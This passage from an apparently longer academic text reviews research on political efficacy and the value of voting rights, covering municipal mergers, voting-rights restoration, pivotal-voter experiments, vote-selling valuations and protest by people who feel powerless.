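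In Denmark, people felt less politically effective when their municipality grew. Researchers had long suspected that small units were better for democracy, but comparing small and large towns was unreliable because people choose where to live. If someone who enjoys local politics moves to a village, village life may seem to have made her confident. In a 2007 reform, the central government merged many municipalities into larger ones and left others alone, so many people's municipality grew without them moving.

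Lassen and Serritzlew (2011), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, used surveys from before and after a reform that merged some municipalities. They compared the change in internal efficacy in merged municipalities with the change in unmerged ones, which they used to estimate what would have happened without the mergers. They also matched similar people across the two groups, in case their residents differed. With both methods, they found that increasing a municipality's size lowered internal efficacy, an effect they call "sizeable".

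The comparison still assumes that the two groups of municipalities would have changed in the same way without the mergers. A merger also means that residents have to deal with a new council and find out which office now handles their planning application. This upheaval could make them feel less competent for a few years even if population size didn't matter. Part of the drop in efficacy would then be due to the upheaval and might fade as people got used to the new arrangements.

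Adding voters and merging municipalities both reduce the weight of each existing vote, but only the Danes felt the reduction. In a municipality with 10,000 voters, for example, giving the vote to 2,000 foreigners reduces each citizen's share of the electorate from one in 10,000 to one in 12,000. Merging the municipality with three others of the same size reduces it to one in 40,000. The merger dilutes a vote far more, which could by itself explain the different results. But probably few people worked out these fractions, and a single vote will hardly ever decide anything in any of the three electorates.

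Residents are more likely to notice how far away their politicians are. When the foreigners get the vote, the number of voters per councillor rises from 500 to 600, but the same 20 councillors still meet in the same building to discuss the same streets, and a resident who knows one of them can still complain to him in person. After the merger, a single council of perhaps 30 members serves all four towns, with about 1,333 voters per councillor, and the councillor she knows may have lost his seat.

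In *Size and Equal Opportunity in the Democratic Process*, Lassen likewise names distance from politicians as one way larger municipalities may lower efficacy. He suggests they may also widen differences in efficacy between social groups. This could happen if, for example, people used to writing formal letters cope better with a remote council than people used to talking to a neighbour. According to *Size and local democracy*, an article on city politics, candidates in larger places also rely more on paid media and professional advice, and residents often see government as remote.

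The two studies also measured different beliefs, external efficacy in Switzerland and internal efficacy in Denmark. Swiss citizens' confidence in their own competence might have held up after a merger or fallen as it did in Denmark. A study would need to measure both beliefs after both kinds of reform to find out.

If distance explains the Danish result, then people's sense of influence depends more on whether they can understand and reach the people who decide than on how much a single vote counts. A government could then make citizens feel less effective by moving decisions somewhere more remote, even if everyone kept the same right to vote.

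### Restoring a vote after a conviction

Millions of Americans cannot vote because of a criminal record. After Virginia's governor restored voting rights to 150,000 people with felony convictions, the political scientist Victoria Shineman ran a field experiment (published in 2020) around the state election of November 2017. Her participants had all lost the right to vote at some point, but by then they could either vote or apply to have their rights restored. She recruited them through newspapers, job sites and flyers that didn't mention politics, and surveyed them before and after the election.

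Between the two surveys, some participants received information about the restoration of voting rights, while others received the same information plus encouragement and practical help to register and vote. Shineman measured external efficacy with statements such as "My vote can make a difference", and internal efficacy with statements about being qualified to take part in politics or serve on a jury. Information alone raised efficacy, and adding encouragement and help raised it further.

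Random assignment largely rules out the explanation that more confident people sought out the information. The size of the effects is less certain, because experiments with limited statistical power tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Shineman reports an average power of 0.75 for her statistically significant results, meaning that if the true effects were as large as her estimates, about one in four repeats of the experiment would fail to detect a given effect.

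A bigger difficulty is that Shineman could randomly assign only information about the right to vote, not the right itself. Participants had the same legal position whether or not they received the information. Those who received it also learned that the governor had chosen to restore the vote to 150,000 people like them, which Shineman acknowledges could have raised their confidence directly. Learning that the governor wanted them back among the voters may have made them feel better about themselves and the government, whatever they thought voting could achieve.

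Shineman's companion study, *Restoring Rights, Restoring Trust*, compared people who received this kind of information or help with a placebo group who heard nothing about voting rights. The first group trusted government and the criminal justice system more, and were more willing to cooperate with the police. Learning that they could vote again, or could apply to do so, therefore improved people's view of the institutions that had punished them, which suggests that they valued the right for more than its effect on election results.

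For many people with convictions, lack of information may be a bigger barrier to voting than the law. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2015), in *Can incarcerated felons be (re)integrated into the political system?*, estimated that 93% of formerly incarcerated Americans were eligible to vote. The Sentencing Project's *Expanding Electoral Engagement Among Justice-Impacted People*, a review by an advocacy group, reports that inviting such people to vote has modestly increased registration and turnout. Invitations may work by raising efficacy, but they may also work simply by telling people they can legally vote or reminding them about an election.

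## Experiments that change how much people think their vote counts

Mergers and new voting rights change people's actual say along with their feelings about it, so these reforms can't show what the feeling does by itself. Several research teams have tried to change only a belief, nearly always a person's estimate of the chance that their own vote will be decisive (the p in the calculus of voting). If the calculus is right, raising p should raise turnout. But people first have to revise their estimate and then act on it, so when turnout doesn't change, it is important to know which step failed.

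### Elections in the laboratory

The calculus of voting is most likely to hold in laboratory elections. Participants play for money, so the experimenter knows how much winning is worth to them and how much voting costs, and they have no reason to vote just to impress their neighbours.

The simplest way to lower p, the probability that one vote decides the election, is to add voters. *The Paradox of Voter Participation* (Levine and Palfrey, 2007) found that turnout was lower in larger electorates, as the theory predicts, and higher when the election looked likely to be close. The study did not ask participants how likely they thought they were to be decisive, so it does not show whether adding voters changed that belief.

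Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, did ask. They divided students at the University of Pittsburgh, 20 at a time, into two groups of ten that played 20 rounds against each other. In each round, a student could buy a token for 18 cents. The group with more tokens won, and each of its members received $1 whether or not they had bought a token. The losers received nothing. A coin toss before each round decided which group would win a tie. The instructions never mentioned voting, but buying a token amounts to casting a vote. B is $1, C is 18 cents and D should be close to zero, so a student who cares only about money should buy whenever p is above 0.18.

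To see how many students should buy, take one whose group loses ties. Her token is decisive if her nine teammates buy exactly as many tokens as the ten opponents. Suppose that each teammate buys with probability q and each opponent with probability 1 − q, so that each opponent refuses with probability q. Her token is then decisive when the teammates who buy and the opponents who refuse add up to exactly ten of the 19 other players. The chance of that is

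p = 92,378 × q^10 × (1 − q)^9

where 92,378 is the number of ways to pick ten people out of 19. Nobody has a reason to change their behaviour when p equals 0.18, because buying and not buying then pay the same on average. This happens when q is about 0.53. The theory therefore predicts turnout of 53% in the group that loses ties and 47% in the other, or 50% overall.

Actual turnout was 47% in the four sessions where Duffy and Tavits asked about beliefs, and 39% in the three where they didn't. (Levine and Palfrey had seen about 37% in sessions of 27 or more people.) The theory predicted total turnout reasonably well.

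The pivotal voter model predicted individual behaviour less well. Before each purchase, students in the four belief sessions estimated the chance that their own choice would be decisive, and could earn up to ten cents for accuracy. The average estimate was 33%, while the true frequency was about 15%. Estimates became more accurate with experience but mostly stayed too high. Students who gave higher estimates were more likely to buy: other things being equal, the predicted chance of buying rose from 15% for someone who saw no chance of being decisive to 34% for someone certain of it. *An experimental test of the pivotal voter model* (Labbé St-Vincent, 2013) found the same link using a different design.

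Of the students who put p above 0.18, 52% bought a token, as did 40% of those who put it lower. The rule that people buy when p exceeds 0.18 was therefore right about 55% of the time, compared with 53% for a prediction that nobody would ever buy. Duffy and Tavits attribute the theory's weakness to mistaken beliefs rather than to a failure to act on them, but their figures show that both were common.

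They also measured beliefs without assigning them at random. Deciding to buy may have led a student to overstate the chance that buying would matter.

Some laboratory voters also seem to vote because they expect their side to win, which is a belief about their group rather than about the chance that their own vote will be decisive. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, found that people voted more when they expected their side to have a larger lead, although a larger lead makes a single vote less likely to matter. Duffy and Tavits's students likewise bought more tokens when their group was going to win ties, the opposite of the prediction. The evidence is split, however, since Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, found higher turnout on the weaker side when they repeated Levine and Palfrey's game with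 nine players.

### After a tied election

In November 2010, the two main candidates for a seat in the Massachusetts House of Representatives received 6,587 votes each. Enos and Fowler (2014), in *Pivotality and Turnout*, used the repeat election the following May to test whether people are more likely to vote when they know that one vote could decide the result. In the last three days of the campaign, student volunteers phoned registered voters. Some voters, chosen at random, heard only a reminder about the election. Others also heard that the last one had ended in a tie, that one more vote would have settled it, and that the new race would probably be close. The new race was close, with a winning margin of 56 votes. The tie was news to many people, as only 41% of respondents in a separate phone survey knew about it.

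Enos and Fowler did not ask people after the call to estimate the chance that their vote would decide the election, so the evidence that the call changed their beliefs is indirect. Some voters responded by assuring the caller that they had voted in November despite personal hardship, or by mentioning a friend who hadn't. People hearing about the tie for the first time presumably raised their estimates, but nobody knows by how much.

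Voters assigned to hear about the tie were only 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote than those assigned to the plain reminder. Only about one call in five got through, which dilutes any effect, but the difference was still only 1.2 points among the 936 people the volunteers reached. With so few people, the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 7, so the experiment rules out a large increase in turnout but not a moderate one.

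Among people who hadn't known that an election was coming, the news of the tie did seem to raise turnout by 18.5 points for those who had voted in at least three of the last nine elections, but by less than 2 points for the rest. The first group contained only 139 people, and Enos and Fowler chose the three-election cutoff arbitrarily. If the effect is real, telling people that their vote counts raises turnout among those who were already close to voting but has little effect on habitual non-voters.

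### Showing voters different polls

For *One in a Million* (2017), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues asked about 6,700 registered voters in 13 American states to predict the margin in their state's 2010 election for governor and to estimate the chance that it would be below 100 votes or below 1,000. Half then saw the closest recent poll in their state, and the other half saw the most lopsided one. On average, the leading candidate was ahead by 2 points in the close polls and by 16 in the lopsided ones. Everyone then answered the questions again, and after the election the researchers checked official records to see who had voted.

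Respondents' first answers were far too high. The median respondent put the chance of a margin below 100 votes at 10%, but only one of the 835 contested elections for governor since 1950 was that close. Even people with a master's degree or doctorate typically said 5%.

If voters mistakenly believe such figures, the calculus of voting could still explain why they vote. Gerber and colleagues estimate that an election with a margin below 100 votes gives each voter roughly a one in 100 chance of being decisive. A voter who sees a 10% chance of such an election would therefore put p at about one in 1,000. If that voter values the right result at $10,000, the expected gain from voting is $10, which is enough to compensate for an hour at the polling station. On this account, people vote because they are bad at estimating small probabilities, and turnout should rise when a poll raises their estimate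 further.

Compared with the lopsided polls, the close polls raised the perceived chance of a margin below 100 votes by 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the median estimate, and narrowed the predicted margin by 2.8 points. But turnout was almost the same, at 71.9% among people who saw a close poll and 72.1% among those who saw a lopsided one.

In 2014, the same team sent postcards with close or lopsided polls to about 125,000 people in seven states. Turnout was 53.8% among those who received a close poll and 53.5% among the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.8 percentage points. The cards also carried a high or low forecast of how many people would vote. A low forecast should raise the probability that one vote decides the election, because each vote is a larger share of the total, but it did not raise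 turnout either.

Turnout is higher in close elections. When Gerber and colleagues combined their two experiments, they concluded that voters' perceptions of closeness account for at most 13% of that pattern. The rest probably comes from things that accompany a close race, such as heavier campaigning and more news coverage.

The polls changed beliefs so little that the results don't rule out a bigger effect from a bigger change. The 2010 data are compatible with turnout rising by up to 0.73 points for each extra point in the perceived chance of a very close race. At that rate, if a group's estimate fell from 20% to zero, its turnout would fall by about 15 points, though the best estimate is less than 2. The 2014 postcards don't lower this upper limit by much. The two polls differed by only about 7 points that year, half as much as in 2010, so they probably changed beliefs about half as much,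 even if everybody read the card. The team did not measure beliefs in 2014. In the published version of the study, Gerber and colleagues (2020) caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the treatments changed beliefs.

A small change in p also reveals little about people who have much more reason to vote than they need. The impartial altruist whose vote was worth $1,000 would still vote if p fell by a quarter, because her vote would still be worth $750. She votes only to affect the result, but in these experiments she would look like someone who ignores it. The findings are mainly evidence against the idea that a small change in p would change whether many people vote.

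### Being observed

Other experimenters have tried to change the rewards of voting itself rather than p, the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested mailings that appealed to civic duty and to people's awareness of being observed. The biggest effects in the large literature on political mailings, which includes this study, are increases in turnout of 5 to 8 percentage points, according to Gerber and colleagues. By comparison, the postcard reporting a close poll raised turnout by only 0.3 points over no postcard.

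A letter about duty or about being observed can make abstaining more uncomfortable, because people who stay at home may have to explain themselves to others or to their own conscience. It gives them no reason to think that their vote will be decisive. In the 2010 polling experiment's post-election survey, 84% of respondents said they had voted, while official records put turnout at 72%. Part of the gap may have arisen because voters were more willing to answer a second survey, but false claims to have voted are common in other studies too. People probably make them because they think voting reflects well on them.

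The comparison between the mailings is rough, because the elections differed and there is no common scale for measuring the strength of a message about a poll against that of a reproach. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the desire for approval and a sense of duty bring many more wavering voters to the polls than a slightly better chance of casting the deciding vote. This would help explain how American turnout could rise while external efficacy collapsed.

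People may vote without valuing their vote. Someone who votes out of duty may care a great deal about keeping the right to vote, but someone who votes only to avoid embarrassment might be relieved if the election were cancelled.

### Doubting one vote and doubting all of them

In the Massachusetts district and the states with the polls, voters had good reason to think that either side could win and that the winner would hold real power. The experiments changed their views on whether one vote would decide the election. None was designed to persuade people that the electorate as a whole has no influence.

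The cooperative building with 300 households shows why the second belief might have a different effect. An owner who knows that her vote will almost certainly not decide who sits on the board can still have good reasons to cast it. The board sets the charges, her neighbours expect her to turn up, and a faction she dislikes could win if everyone on her side stayed at home. If she then learns that the bank holding the building's mortgage makes every decision and the board merely signs the papers, her vote is still as likely as before to decide who sits on the board, but the board's membership no longer affects anything she cares about.

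In the calculus of voting, doubting that one's own vote matters lowers p, the perceived chance that it decides the election. Doubting that voters together have any influence lowers B, the value of having one's side win. If B is zero, pB is zero even for a perfect altruist. Doubt about voters' collective influence could also weaken the motives that keep people voting when p is tiny. Many people see voting as doing their share of a joint task, and may feel no duty to contribute if the task achieves nothing. Neighbours are also unlikely to think less of someone for skipping a vote they also consider pointless. Habit and party loyalty might still keep some people voting.

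In an older experiment, André Blais and Robert Young taught randomly chosen students about the paradox of voting, the puzzle of why people vote when a single vote almost never matters. According to Gerber and colleagues, the lesson lowered turnout by 7 percentage points, and Blais and Young thought it did so by weakening the students' sense of duty. The lesson was still about single votes, but it had a far larger effect than a lopsided poll, perhaps because it gave students a reason to doubt the point of voting in any election, not just in one that looked safe for one side.

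Researchers could test the broader doubt in towns whose councils control only part of their budgets. They could randomly give residents one of two true accounts, describing either decisions the council changed after voters replaced the ruling party or decisions the national government makes for the council. They would then ask how likely one vote is to decide the next council election, and how much difference the town's voters can make together. If only the second answer differed between the groups, the researchers could use official turnout records to test whether that belief affects voting. To test whether it also affects residents' willingness to defend their vote, the researchers could give each resident $20 and invite them to donate some of it to a campaign against postponing the election.

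## Studies of what people would take to give up their vote

People who don't vote may still care about being allowed to. Turnout figures can't show whether they do, but offering them money for their vote can. If a woman who never meant to vote turns down $50 for hers, having the vote is worth at least $50 to her. Her vote would almost certainly not have changed the result, so she probably wants to keep it for some other reason.

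### What a price measures

In the earlier example of the calculus of voting, the possible effect of a voter's vote was worth a tenth of a cent to her. If she cared about nothing else, she would gladly sell her vote for a dollar and skip the trip to the polls.

To see what a higher price would mean, let R be what having the right is worth to her whether or not she uses it. If she keeps the right, she can vote, which is worth pB + D − C to her, or stay at home, which is worth nothing. She will do whichever is better, so the lowest price she should accept is

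R + max(pB + D − C, 0)

where "max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets. For someone who wouldn't have voted, the second part is zero and the price is simply R. For someone who would have voted, the price mixes the worth of the right with the worth of using it.

An experimenter can separate the two parts by also offering people money to stay at home this time while keeping their right to vote. Someone who accepts that offer loses only the second part, so the difference between the two prices is R. The impartial altruist, whose vote was worth $1,000 because of its possible effect on everyone else, would ask $990 for either, since not voting saves her $10 of time. Her R is zero despite her high price, because she values the right only for what she can do with it.

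R can include pride in being a full member of the community and the wish to keep the option of voting after all. It can also include disgust at selling votes, which is harder to interpret. A man might refuse to sell his vote because he thinks votes shouldn't be for sale, just as he might refuse to sell a place he doesn't need in a hospital queue.

### An offer that rewards honesty

If an experimenter simply asks people to name a price, many will name a high one and expect to haggle. Economists avoid this with an incentive-compatible offer, meaning one where people do best by giving their true price. A typical version works as follows:

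1. The participant writes down the lowest price she would accept.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, for example between €0 and €100.
3. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells and receives the drawn price.
4. If the drawn price is lower than hers, she keeps what she has.

Suppose her true minimum is €50. If she writes €80 and the draw is €65, she misses a sale that would have left her €15 better off. If she writes €30 and the draw is €40, she has to sell her vote for €40 when it is worth €50 to her. Her answer affects whether she sells but not the price, so she gains nothing by misstating her minimum.

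But small misstatements cost her very little. If every price is equally likely, writing €80 loses her €4.50 on average, while writing €55 loses her only about 12 cents, so she has little reason to think hard about the exact figure. The €100 maximum price also limits what the experimenter can learn, because anyone who asks for more counts as refusing every price.

### Real offers during real elections

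*Do people care about democracy?* (Güth and Weck-Hannemann, 1997) used an incentive-compatible offer to measure what German students would accept for their right to vote in the national election of 16 October 1994. A few days before the election, the students could exchange their voting documents for cash, and they filled in a questionnaire about why people vote. The chance of casting the deciding vote in a national election is so small that it could explain almost none of the price set by a selfish student who understood the odds. But students who sold also couldn't vote, so the offer alone can't separate the value of having the right from the satisfaction of using it.

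The best direct evidence on that distinction comes from *The Value of the Right to Vote* (2015), for which Tontrup and Morton offered people money for their voting rights during a real election. Significantly more participants refused to sell than later voted, so some turned down money to keep a right they did not use.

This result alone could mean that some students overestimated how likely they were to vote. A student might refuse the money on Monday because she intends to vote on Thursday, and then oversleep. She would have valued voting rather than the right to vote. But she should then be equally reluctant to take money for staying at home, since either deal would stop her voting. Tontrup and Morton found that people accepted money for abstaining more readily than for giving up the right itself. In the terms used above, R was greater than zero. They call this "rights utility", the satisfaction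 people get from their democratic rights and their status as voters whether or not they take part.

The comparison does not show what R consists of. Selling the right may have felt more shameful than accepting money to stay at home. Participants may also have wanted to be able to change their minds, for instance if a scandal broke the day before the election. Someone paid to abstain might still be able to vote by giving up the payment, which is impossible after selling the right. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that non-voters would not miss the right. Tontrup and Morton conclude that low turnout does not justify restricting direct participation or adopting quorum rules, which cancel a vote if too few people take part.

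### Paying students to vote

Tontrup and Morton also tested whether non-voters care about elections by paying students to vote, regardless of whom they voted for. They used the student parliament election at the University of Münster in Germany, where only about 20% of students normally vote. *Exploring the Value of Voting Rights* (Morton and Tontrup, 2011) sets out a plan to recruit 100 students and offer half of them money to vote. Each of these students would name a payment between €0 and €10 for voting, or a higher figure if they didn't want to vote. A participant would then draw an amount from an urn, and any student who had asked for less than that amount would agree to vote in return for it.

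This procedure identifies students who would not have voted without pay, because they asked for money. If they saw voting only as a paid task, they might tick any box and leave, so the researchers tested what students knew about the election before and after it. They also planned to give the same tests to the other 50 students, who received no offer, because the first test alone could prompt people to read about the parties.

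Morton and Tontrup's data-protection plan was designed to let them check who had actually voted without breaking the secrecy of the experiment. Each student would write their name and a code number on a form and seal it in an envelope. After the election, a representative of the student parliament would open the envelopes, look up the names on the electoral roll and tell the researchers which code numbers belonged to voters. The researchers would never learn the names, and the representative would never learn what anyone had chosen in the experiment. Checking the roll matters because, as the American polling experiment suggested, people's own reports of whether they voted are unreliable.

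Tontrup and Morton report in *Abstinence is Not Indifference* that 95% of students voted when offered compensation. If the experiment kept to the planned lottery, most of them must have asked for very little, because a student who asked for €5 had only a 50% chance of a deal. Students learned more about the election before voting, including those who would not have voted without the payment. Students who had put a higher value on their voting right beforehand tended to improve their knowledge more.

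These students may have prepared because they cared about the student parliament, or because they felt they should do a paid task properly. The link with their earlier valuations favours the first explanation, though conscientious students might both value their vote highly and prepare for it. The experiment also suggests that small inconveniences had a lot to do with the usual 80% abstention, since students who will vote for a euro can't object very strongly to voting.

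### Asking prices and buying prices

People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, and the difference is unusually large for votes. Saito (2021), in *Loss Aversion for the Value of Voting Rights*, gave American citizens scenarios about the 2020 presidential election and Japanese citizens scenarios about an invented direct election for prime minister. Across the experiments, people asked 5 to 27 times as much for a ballot as they would pay for one, compared with about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much for ordinary goods. People even wanted more compensation for a 10% dilution of their voting rights than they would pay to get full voting rights.

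Saito attributes the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, and suggests that it may help explain why existing voters resist giving others the vote. But Swiss citizens' average sense of influence did not fall when foreign residents gained a local vote, even though this diluted their own votes. The scenarios asked people to put a price on dilution, which may have drawn their attention to a loss they would otherwise have overlooked.

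A high asking price is not a straightforward measure of how much people care about their vote, because some of it may reflect a general reluctance to trade. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) found the same gap between selling and buying prices for lottery tickets, in surveys of 4,000 American adults who made their choices for real money. They found little evidence that the gap was related to loss aversion about risk, which puts the usual explanation for it in doubt.

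People's incomes also limit how much they can pay to protect a vote, but not how much they can refuse for it. A pensioner with $100 to spare can turn down $5,000 for his vote, but he can't spend $5,000 protecting it. Refusing to sell a vote therefore doesn't show that somebody would pay to defend it. The flat owner who did nothing to protect her vote might still have turned down a generous offer for it. To measure how much people would pay to defend a vote, an experimenter could give participants $100, tell them they will lose their vote unless they pay, and see how much they spend. Even that would be easier than defending a vote in real life, because participants would know that paying would save their vote, whereas someone who pays a lawyer or joins a protest may still lose.

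### Offers from a campaign worker

Many Americans say they would sell a vote for little money. Just before the November 2016 elections, the polling firm YouGov asked a national sample of 1,000 adults to imagine that a campaign worker offered them $25 to vote for a particular candidate for Congress. Those who refused got higher offers, up to $1,000. For the presidential election, respondents picked the lowest amount they would accept from a list. In November 2018, researchers repeated the questions with 1,206 people recruited through MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table shows the percentage of respondents who said they would sell.

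| Offer | Congress, 2016 | President, 2016 | Congress, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| $100 or less | 19.8 | 10.4 | 22 |
| $1,000 or less | 32.1 | 28.5 | 42 |

The 2016 figures for Congress are close to results from countries where vote buying is much more common. About 11% of rural Brazilians said they would sell their vote for around $21, and 12% of Bulgarians for roughly $20 to $35. But about two-thirds of Americans in the 2016 sample refused even $1,000 for a vote that was extremely unlikely to decide the outcome.

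Respondents to the 2018 survey also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that so many others vote in national elections that "it doesn't matter much to me whether I vote or not". Those who disagreed more strongly were less willing to sell their vote. In a model that controlled for income, age, education and party loyalty, among other things, the share who would sell a congressional vote for $25 fell by 3.9 percentage points with each step towards strong disagreement. The fall per step was 7.7 points for $100 or less and 10.2 points for $1,000 or less. Between the two ends of the scale, the model implies a difference of about 16 points at $25 and 41 points at $1,000.

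The American result may mean only that people who don't care whether they vote will sell their vote for less, rather than that people who feel powerless value it less. The statement combines a belief about influence (so many others vote) with indifference to voting (it doesn't matter much to me). In the 1966 Amsterdam survey, many people who rejected this statement did not reject the claim that people like them have no say. A better test would use the claim about having no say, and check whether people who feel powerless but still care about voting are more willing to sell.

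The 2018 survey included two small experiments. Some respondents read a message urging them to do their civic duty and vote, and some read that their vote might make the difference. Neither message changed people's willingness to sell their votes. A single sentence is a weak treatment, as the earlier experiments with polls showed, but this result does not support the idea that feeling more influential makes people keep their votes.

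Among people who gave the highest possible score to the importance of living in a democracy, 6.6% would have sold for $25, compared with 14.1% of everyone else. Even in the first group, nearly a third would have sold for $1,000 or less.

The offers in these surveys were hypothetical, and it's unclear in which direction that biases the answers. Selling a vote is illegal, so some people who would do it may not have admitted it. Others may have said yes but would be ashamed to take money from a real campaign worker. Tontrup and Morton's participants, by contrast, gave up real money when they refused.

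### Selling one vote and surrendering the right

People who accept the campaign worker's offer also give up much less than the right to vote. The scenario did not name the candidate, so respondents could imagine being paid to vote for somebody they already supported. They could also plan to take the money and vote as they liked, because the ballot is secret, although a quarter of respondents in another American survey did not think their votes were kept secret. And they would keep their vote for every later election.

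Someone who sells a vote may even have a strong interest in keeping the right to vote, because it is a source of income. In the nineteenth century, when parties in the United States and Britain often paid for votes, many voters believed they had a right to sell theirs. To protect that income, voters in at least one Ohio county threatened to vote against the first party that agreed to stop buying votes.

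Offering to sell a vote can also be a protest. During the 2000 presidential campaign, more than 15,000 Americans quickly registered with a website that let them offer their votes for sale. One of them called it a political statement, saying that lobbyists were already buying influence behind closed doors. This person may have cared a good deal about equal influence and offered to sell the vote because influence already seemed unequal.

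A low price for one vote is also a poor guide to what people would take for everybody's votes together. Suppose one owner in the cooperative building of 300 households wants to turn the garden into a car park. She would gain $50,000, and each of the other 299 owners would lose $1,000. With her own vote, she needs 150 more for a majority. She offers $50 for each vote, and every owner reasons that the plan will probably pass anyway, in which case refusing would lose them the $50 as well as the garden. She gets her majority for $7,500, and the other owners lose $299,000 between them, even though each seller made a sensible decision.

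*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2012) models this problem mathematically for groups whose members can trade votes before choosing between two options. Whenever votes are traded in the model, one person ends up with enough of them to decide alone. The group then does worse on average than under ordinary majority voting if it is large enough, or if its members' stakes in the decision are not very unequal.

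Felt powerlessness makes such a purchase easier. The more certain voters are that their own vote won't decide the outcome, the less they will ask for it, and they may all be right about their own vote. This is one reason for laws against selling votes. A person can accept $25 from a campaign worker for their vote and consistently support a law that would have prevented the sale, because the law would also stop everyone else from selling.

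### Paying for a share of power

People will also pay for a vote that has almost no effect, at least when the group's decision matters. In an experiment in *Why Votes Have a Value*, participants could buy the right to take part in a shareholder vote. They paid a significant premium for it, although a fully rational participant would have paid nothing extra, because one vote had a negligible effect on their earnings. Overconfidence could not explain the size of the premium, and controlling the firm brought no private benefits.

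The premium disappeared when the vote had no material consequences for the participants. The study concludes that people enjoy being part of a group that exercises power, even if their own contribution is negligible.

This is some of the most useful evidence on the difference between doubting one vote and doubting all of them. People were willing to pay even when a single vote had only a tiny effect, but not when the group's decision had no consequences. If citizens think the same way, they could still value voting while knowing that no single vote counts, but not if they believed that elections decide nothing important.

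Citizens may think differently from shareholders in an experiment, whose votes carry no history or status and who don't feel insulted at being left out. Citizens might refuse to give up a vote for a powerless parliament just because losing it would mark them as inferior to those who kept theirs. Tontrup and Morton's finding about the right itself fits this possibility but doesn't confirm it, because they did not compare elections to powerful and powerless bodies. They could do so by offering to buy students' right to vote for two committees, one that controls a budget and one that only gives advice. If the price of the right fell to nothing for the advisory committee, the students would value a share of power more than their status as voters.

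When shares with more votes sell for little more than other shares in the same company, it doesn't mean that investors think votes are worthless. Some companies issue two classes of shares that differ mainly in their voting rights, and the extra price of the shares with more votes is called the voting premium. According to Levit, Malenko and Maug (2023), in *The Voting Premium*, this premium does not measure the value of voting rights or voting power. In their model, it arises when a large minority shareholder buys shares from investors who disagree, in order to change who the other shareholders are. Small shareholders can benefit from these trades without paying for them, which can even make the premium negative.

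### Being heard without having influence

People may also value a chance to speak that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a factory manager has already signed next year's shift rota. She invites the staff to a meeting, listens to them and changes nothing. If the meeting makes the workers think the rota is fairer, being heard matters to them apart from any influence it brings.

An experimenter could test this by letting some workers speak before the decision, letting others speak after telling them it is final, and giving the rest no chance to speak. Comparing those who spoke too late with those who never spoke would show how much workers value being heard even when they can't influence the decision. Comparing those who spoke in time with those who spoke too late would show how much the hope of influence adds to that value.

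If people do find a decision fairer after a hearing that couldn't change it, a government could hold meetings and invite comments, and gain much of the acceptance that comes with sharing power without giving any up. The people consulted would feel fairly treated and so have less reason to demand real influence. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that anybody was listening. When workers wrongly believe that the manager might still change the rota, the consultation depends on deception and can fail when they find out, but a hearing that people value for its own sake could still make a decision seem fairer even after everyone knew it couldn't change the outcome.

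Evidence from real political rights can't easily settle the matter, because those rights usually bring influence as well. In their plan for the Münster experiment, Morton and Tontrup cite research by Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who found that Swiss citizens were more satisfied with their lives in cantons that gave them more say in political decisions. Those citizens may have enjoyed taking part, but their cantons may also have made better decisions because more people had a say, or differed in other ways that made people happier. The same problem applies to the Americans with convictions who trusted government more after learning about the restoration of their voting rights, since those rights were real.

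People do react when a vote is visibly unfair. In an online experiment, participants elected rules of conduct and then decided whether to follow them. In some elections, participants were asked to pay for their vote to count, were offered money to vote differently, or were excluded if they had low incomes. Participants were less likely to follow the elected rules after these elections than after a fair one, but only when following them meant acting for the benefit of others. The effect appeared mainly among people who said in a separate questionnaire two weeks later that they valued democratic institutions highly.

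Withholding cooperation in this way can put pressure on whoever runs an unfair election. But it falls far short of making a sacrifice to defend an equal say, because people often give up less by ignoring a rule that benefits others than by following it. Token consultation is also harder to recognise than a charge for voting. The factory workers can see that the manager invited all of them, but not whether she had already made up her mind.

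## Studies of protest by people who feel powerless

Marchers give up at least an afternoon to be heard, and some risk tear gas or arrest. Protest is therefore closer to defending an equal say than voting or refusing to sell a vote is. Feeling ignored by the government could discourage people from protesting, because they have little hope of an answer, or push them to protest, because they have little reason to rely on letters and elections.

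### Competent but distrustful

The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1968 that people mobilise most readily when they have high internal efficacy but little trust in government. People who trust the authorities see no need to pressure them, while those who feel incompetent don't expect to succeed. Suppose the board of the cooperative building proposed to restrict votes to the owners of larger flats. Under Gamson's hypothesis, the owner most likely to mobilise would be one who suspects the board's motives and understands the bylaws well enough to challenge them. An equally suspicious neighbour who can't make sense of the bylaws would probably only complain.

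Gamson's mobilisers are the "dissidents" in the fourfold classification that Mierina took from Jeffery Paige. Johnson (2017), in *Putting Out Fire With Gasoline in Tahrir Square*, lists Paige's 1971 article among the works that built on Gamson's hypothesis. Later tests have given mixed results. In *Putting out Fire with Gasoline* (2013), a study of where people get their political information, dissidents were more likely to protest than people high in both efficacy and trust, who preferred conventional activities. But *Race, Sociopolitical Participation and Black Empowerment* found, in a 1987 national survey with 544 Black respondents, that the most active of them were high in both efficacy and trust. Earlier research had found that the most active Black Americans were confident and distrustful, as Gamson would have predicted.

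The two results may be compatible, because the 1987 analysis looked at social and political participation in general. Much of that activity, such as contacting an official, makes more sense to someone who expects a fair hearing, so distrust is a weaker reason for it than for protesting.

Protest may also produce dissidents. In the Czech panel described earlier, adolescents who had protested later felt more competent but less heard. A single survey taken after those protests would have found confident, disaffected protesters and seemed to confirm Gamson's claim, even if none of them had felt that way beforehand.

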